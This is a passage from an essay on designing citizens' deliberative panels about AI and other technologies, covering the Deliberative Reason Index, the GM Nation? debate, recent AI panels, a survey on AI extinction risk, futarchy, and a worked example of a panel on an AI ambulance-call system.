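Dryzek and Niemeyer admit that every meta-consensus also excludes something, and they would not want one that covered Nazi values or crackpot science. On an AI panel, organisers risk treating "no machine should do this" as a failure to engage with the question rather than as an answer to it.

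### Do people who share reasons share preferences?

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, offer a way to measure whether a panel's choices fit its reasons. For their Deliberative Reason Index, each participant sorts about 20 to 40 statements from "most agree" to "most disagree" and then ranks a handful of policies. The researchers take every possible pair of participants and calculate how closely the two agree on the statements (a correlation c) and on the policies (a correlation p). The pair is consistent if the two numbers match. Its distance from a perfect match is

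d = |c − p| / √2.

Kira and Leo mostly agree about the statements (c = 0.8) but not about the policies (p = −0.2), so their distance is 0.71. Maya and Noah disagree about both (c = −0.3, p = −0.4), and their distance is only 0.07. Maya and Noah do better on the index because they disagree about policy about as much as they disagree about reasons. A group scores higher when the distances for its pairs are smaller, and a group that answered at random would score about 0.

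The score rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, by about 0.11 on average across participants. Some of the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jury on a road through an Australian rainforest | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Uppsala group that wrote its own rules and had mindfulness training | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Uppsala group that heard the rules from organisers | 0.34 | 0.53 |
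| Uppsala comparison group, with no deliberation | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Australian jury on genome editing | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Comparison group for genome editing, with no deliberation | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The rainforest jury improved most. Niemeyer and colleagues think campaigners on both sides had polarised the jurors, who agreed more about the considerations than their choices suggested. At first, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four of the twelve jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the road.

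Group-building exercises at the start, especially letting participants write their own rules, had the largest effect of any design feature. They helped most on complicated subjects, which is encouraging for deliberation about AI. Giving a panel direct influence over policy seemed to lower the score on complicated subjects, perhaps because participants started to bargain. These comparisons rest on only 16 forums, so they are useful to an organiser but tentative.

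The index can be misleading when a panellist objects on principle. Two panellists might sort 30 statements almost identically (c = 0.9), except that one strongly agrees that no machine should ever do the job in question. If that single statement leads her to rank the policies in the opposite order (p = −1), the pair's distance is 1.34, close to the maximum of 1.41. She has reasoned well from a side constraint, but this counts as a failure because the index is built on the assumption that one statement in 30 should make only a small difference.

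The score can also rise simply because dissenters leave. In a forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics left once they realised that their views would not prevail, and the score then improved. An organiser who uses the index should report how many people left and what they thought. Calculating c separately for value statements and forecasts would also help, because the standard version mixes them, so organisers cannot tell which kind of disagreement lies behind a difference over policy.

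### GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored a much larger consultation, a public debate called *GM Nation?*, on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, there were six regional events and between 400 and 700 local meetings, and people returned about 37,000 feedback forms. Just over half of those who took part in the open debate wanted no GM crops grown in the UK under any circumstances.

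Anyone could attend, so people with strong opinions were more likely to come. Just after the debate, the pollster MORI interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*. Times Higher Education reported that 36% were against GM food and almost four in ten were neither for nor against it. The organisers had also recruited ten small groups of people with no particular involvement in the subject, who met twice, two weeks apart. The groups wanted to delay GM crops rather than abandon them. As they learned more, they became more convinced of the medical benefits and more worried about the risks.

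The government had commissioned a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits alongside the debate. In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, gave the government's answer, telling the House of Commons that there was "no scientific case for a blanket ban" (Hansard, 2004). She opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape that the government had tested, because of their effects on wildlife, but approved one kind of maize in principle, with conditions.

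Beckett had good reasons not to treat the debate as a vote. Its participants had selected themselves, and the commission that proposed it had said it was not meant as a referendum. She also promised labels so that shoppers could choose, which answers some objections that have nothing to do with safety. But a scientific case doesn't answer people who want no GM crops under any circumstances. Some of them may have meant only that they were very worried, as many people who say "no matter what" do. Nobody could tell how many, because no one followed up the feedback form by asking what they would think if the crops were safe.

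The Open University reports that critics found it especially unhelpful to separate the social side of the controversy from the science and the economics. Organisers who want to keep values and forecasts apart risk the same problem. If one body hears the public's values and another assesses the risks, a minister can respond to the public's values by citing the risk assessment. Organisers need to ask the same people about both, so that they can see how each person's forecasts bear on what that person wants.

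### When officials hear only questions about risk

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, thinks officials habitually made this mistake. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), he argues that they reduced the question of whether Britain should have GM farming, and on what conditions, to whether it was safe. They could then explain opposition only as ignorance of the science. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008), he argues that to call something a "risk issue" is to claim that the public cares only about risk, and therefore that people who reject the experts' conclusion must have rejected or misunderstood the experts' science.

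Even choosing which risk to study can favor one side. Wynne says experts in the 1970s defined the risk of nuclear power as the number of deaths from routine releases of radiation. That definition left out long-lived waste, nuclear weapons and the threat to civil liberties, so someone worried about those could accept the experts' figure and still oppose nuclear power.

Wynne relies on interviews and discussions in which people could raise their own concerns. He reports that they worried less about the risks experts had calculated than about effects nobody had predicted. They wanted officials to admit that there would be surprises, have a plan for dealing with them, and let the public discuss who was developing the technology and why. They did not usually conclude that the technology should stop. A panel that asks only whether a technology is safe or should be banned will miss these concerns.

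Wynne makes sweeping claims about how officials think, and he supports them with individual cases rather than numbers. But the small GM Nation? groups are more consistent with his account than with the idea that opposition comes from ignorance, because their members grew more worried about risks as they learned. Wynne also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate scientific questions from political ones. This is a fair objection to a panel whose organisers decide which harms to forecast, but it is weaker if the panellists choose the harms.

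### What AI panels have asked

Most recent panels on AI have started by asking how people should use it. In November 2025 a group of companies including Meta and Microsoft worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to consult 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. The guiding questions, published in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. A participant who thinks nobody should hand decisions to an agent could say so only by rejecting the questions. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that later joined the forum, asks in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* what "leeway and limits" agents should have. That question is better because a participant can answer that agents should have no leeway.

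A month earlier the same Stanford lab had run a *deliberative poll*, which surveys people before and after they discuss a subject and compares them with a control group that did not take part. The comparison makes it possible to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the week's news. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals from a Colorado law that regulates algorithms used to make decisions about people. But a poll about how to regulate these algorithms is a poor way to find people who think no algorithm should decide who gets a loan, because they may support the strictest rule on the list.

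Smaller panels have set limits on AI even when the organisers asked about its use. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports on a jury of 24 people that met from September to December 2024 and made 25 recommendations. The jurors based these on the belief that AI in healthcare "should always work alongside humans". In Switzerland, 40 randomly selected citizens produced 20 proposals that centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*.

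Jurors could want AI to work "alongside humans" because they worry about mistakes or because they think patients are owed a human being. The organisers could have found out which by asking each juror whether AI should still have to work alongside humans if it did better alone.

It also matters who is on the panel. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day meeting of 99 stakeholders in spring 2026. The meeting's report recommended a citizens' assembly. Some evidence supports this recommendation. In a pair of forums on the same medical subject, Niemeyer and colleagues found that ordinary citizens' scores rose from 0.21 to 0.50, while stakeholders' fell from 0.33 to 0.27.

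### An evening at Harvard

Opinions about AI risk can change in a single evening. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares summarised the case that advanced AI could kill everyone, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

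Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed the same for 54. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimates and none raised them.

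The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to report more worry after such a talk. They take people's increased confidence as a sign that beliefs had really changed. That may be right, but a persuasive speaker with a weak case could have the same effect. A panel should hear from several speakers who disagree before it makes its forecasts.

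The survey asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so that someone who expected governments to step in would not give a low number for that reason. A public deliberation could usefully do the same, to keep forecasts about the technology separate from forecasts about politics.

The survey also included a question on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% agreed, although only 57% put the risk at 40% or more. So at least 36% of the audience wanted to make it a priority even though they put the risk below 40%. But nobody asked whether companies should be banned from building such systems, or whether people would want a ban if the risk were small, so the results cannot show what anyone's view of a ban depends on.

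### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson would separate values from forecasts much more strictly. In his proposal, *futarchy*, voters elect representatives who define a numerical measure of how well the country is doing. People then bet on what that measure will be with a proposed policy and without it. Organisers refund the bets about whichever case doesn't happen. If bettors clearly expect a better result with the policy, it becomes law.

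Betting gives people a reason to be honest about what they expect. Someone who overestimates how many mistakes a machine will make because she finds the machine degrading would lose money, and so would an enthusiast who underestimates the number.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a city is deciding whether an AI system should answer calls to its ambulance line. Bettors expect the system to prevent 30 deaths a year, but also expect 20,000 frightened callers to talk to a machine instead of a person. If the city counts each lost conversation as one-thousandth of a death, the conversations count as 20 deaths and the system wins by 10. At one five-hundredth, they count as 40 and the system loses by 10, even though the forecasts are the same. If the city leaves conversations out of its measure, as it well might because deaths are easier to count, the system wins easily and the bettors never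 consider the callers.

The usual objection to Hanson is that choosing what to measure is already a value choice. He can accept this, since he wants voters to control that choice through their representatives. The objection is stronger when applied to how the measure is drafted, because experts may settle a moral question while appearing to settle a technical one. A score that ranks total results also cannot express a side constraint, such as a rule that every caller is entitled to speak to a human.

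Bets have limits as forecasts too. A city might adopt the system only after a successful trial, so bettors would expect good results wherever cities adopt it, even if the system contributed little. Nobody could also collect on a correct bet that humans will go extinct. A panel can use the useful part of Hanson's idea by asking for forecasts precise enough to score later, and perhaps offering a small prize for accuracy, without letting the forecasts determine the decision.

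### A panel of 100

The ambulance line example can also show how a panel might work. Suppose the city selects 100 residents at random. The numbers that follow are invented.

1. Before any expert speaks, panellists write down their hopes and objections in their own words. Moderators may group similar ones and sort out which kind of premise each contains, but the person who wrote an objection has to approve any change in its wording.
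2. Panellists write their own rules for the discussion and choose which effects they want to forecast. They also say who should answer for effects that nobody predicted.
3. After hearing experts who disagree, they privately fill in two separate sheets. One asks for forecasts, such as how many of every 1,000 emergencies the system will fail to recognise in its first year. The other asks them to rank what matters to them, and to mark anything they think the city must not trade away. Half the panel completes the forecasts first and half the rankings, in case the order affects the answers.
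4. They say what they would want if the forecasts turned out differently. Moderators check that each person has understood the question.
5. They vote on a list of options that includes refusing the system altogether.

At the start, 42 panellists would let the system answer calls and 58 would not. A council that saw only this vote might conclude that most residents object to talking to a machine.

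Human operators currently miss 5 emergencies in every 1,000. In the fourth step, each panellist names the highest miss rate at which they would still accept the system. Twenty say 3 per 1,000, thirty-four say 5 and ten say 7. Twelve would accept it even at 8, the highest rate on the form, and twenty-four would not accept it at any rate. Three people initially fill in the form backwards and correct it when a moderator asks.

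| Emergencies missed per 1,000 | Would accept the system | Would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76 | 24 |
| 5 | 56 | 44 |
| 7 | 22 | 78 |
| 8 | 12 | 88 |

The council now knows, before it runs a trial, which results would change the panel's vote. Some of the disagreement would remain even with a perfect forecast, because panellists have different thresholds.

Moderators then talk to the 24 who refused the system at every rate. Ten would accept it if the city kept enough operators to take over when it failed, so their objection depends on another forecast. Six would accept it if it ended a four-minute wait for an operator, so their principle has a limit. Eight still refuse. Moderators also question the 12 who accepted the system at 8. Nine would give it up if it missed 20, while three would keep it whatever the rate, because they think callers have a right to use it.

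The panel's report should include these eleven people, with their reasons in their own words. The council has to decide whether to accept those reasons. Letting callers ask for a person at the start of the call might satisfy some of the eight, and the council can ask them whether it would.

A sample of 100 gives only a rough idea of what the whole city thinks. If 8 panellists refuse in every case, the share of residents who would do the same is probably between 4% and 15%. The 56 to 44 majority is also too narrow to show that most residents would accept a system that misses 5 emergencies.

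Several signs would suggest that such a panel has failed:

- People could choose between versions of the system but could not vote against having one.
- Panellists' forecasts of missed emergencies rose after a speech about dignity that contained no evidence about emergencies.
- The panel came closer to agreement mainly because its strongest objectors stopped attending.
- Every objection in the report is about something the city can measure, though the ones people wrote on the first morning were not.
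- The report gives an average acceptable error rate, which leaves out the people who would not accept any rate.
- Nobody told the panellists what the council would do with their advice. The same uncertainty made participants in GM Nation? cynical about its purpose.
- The council replies to the eight who refused in every case by telling them how few emergencies the system misses.
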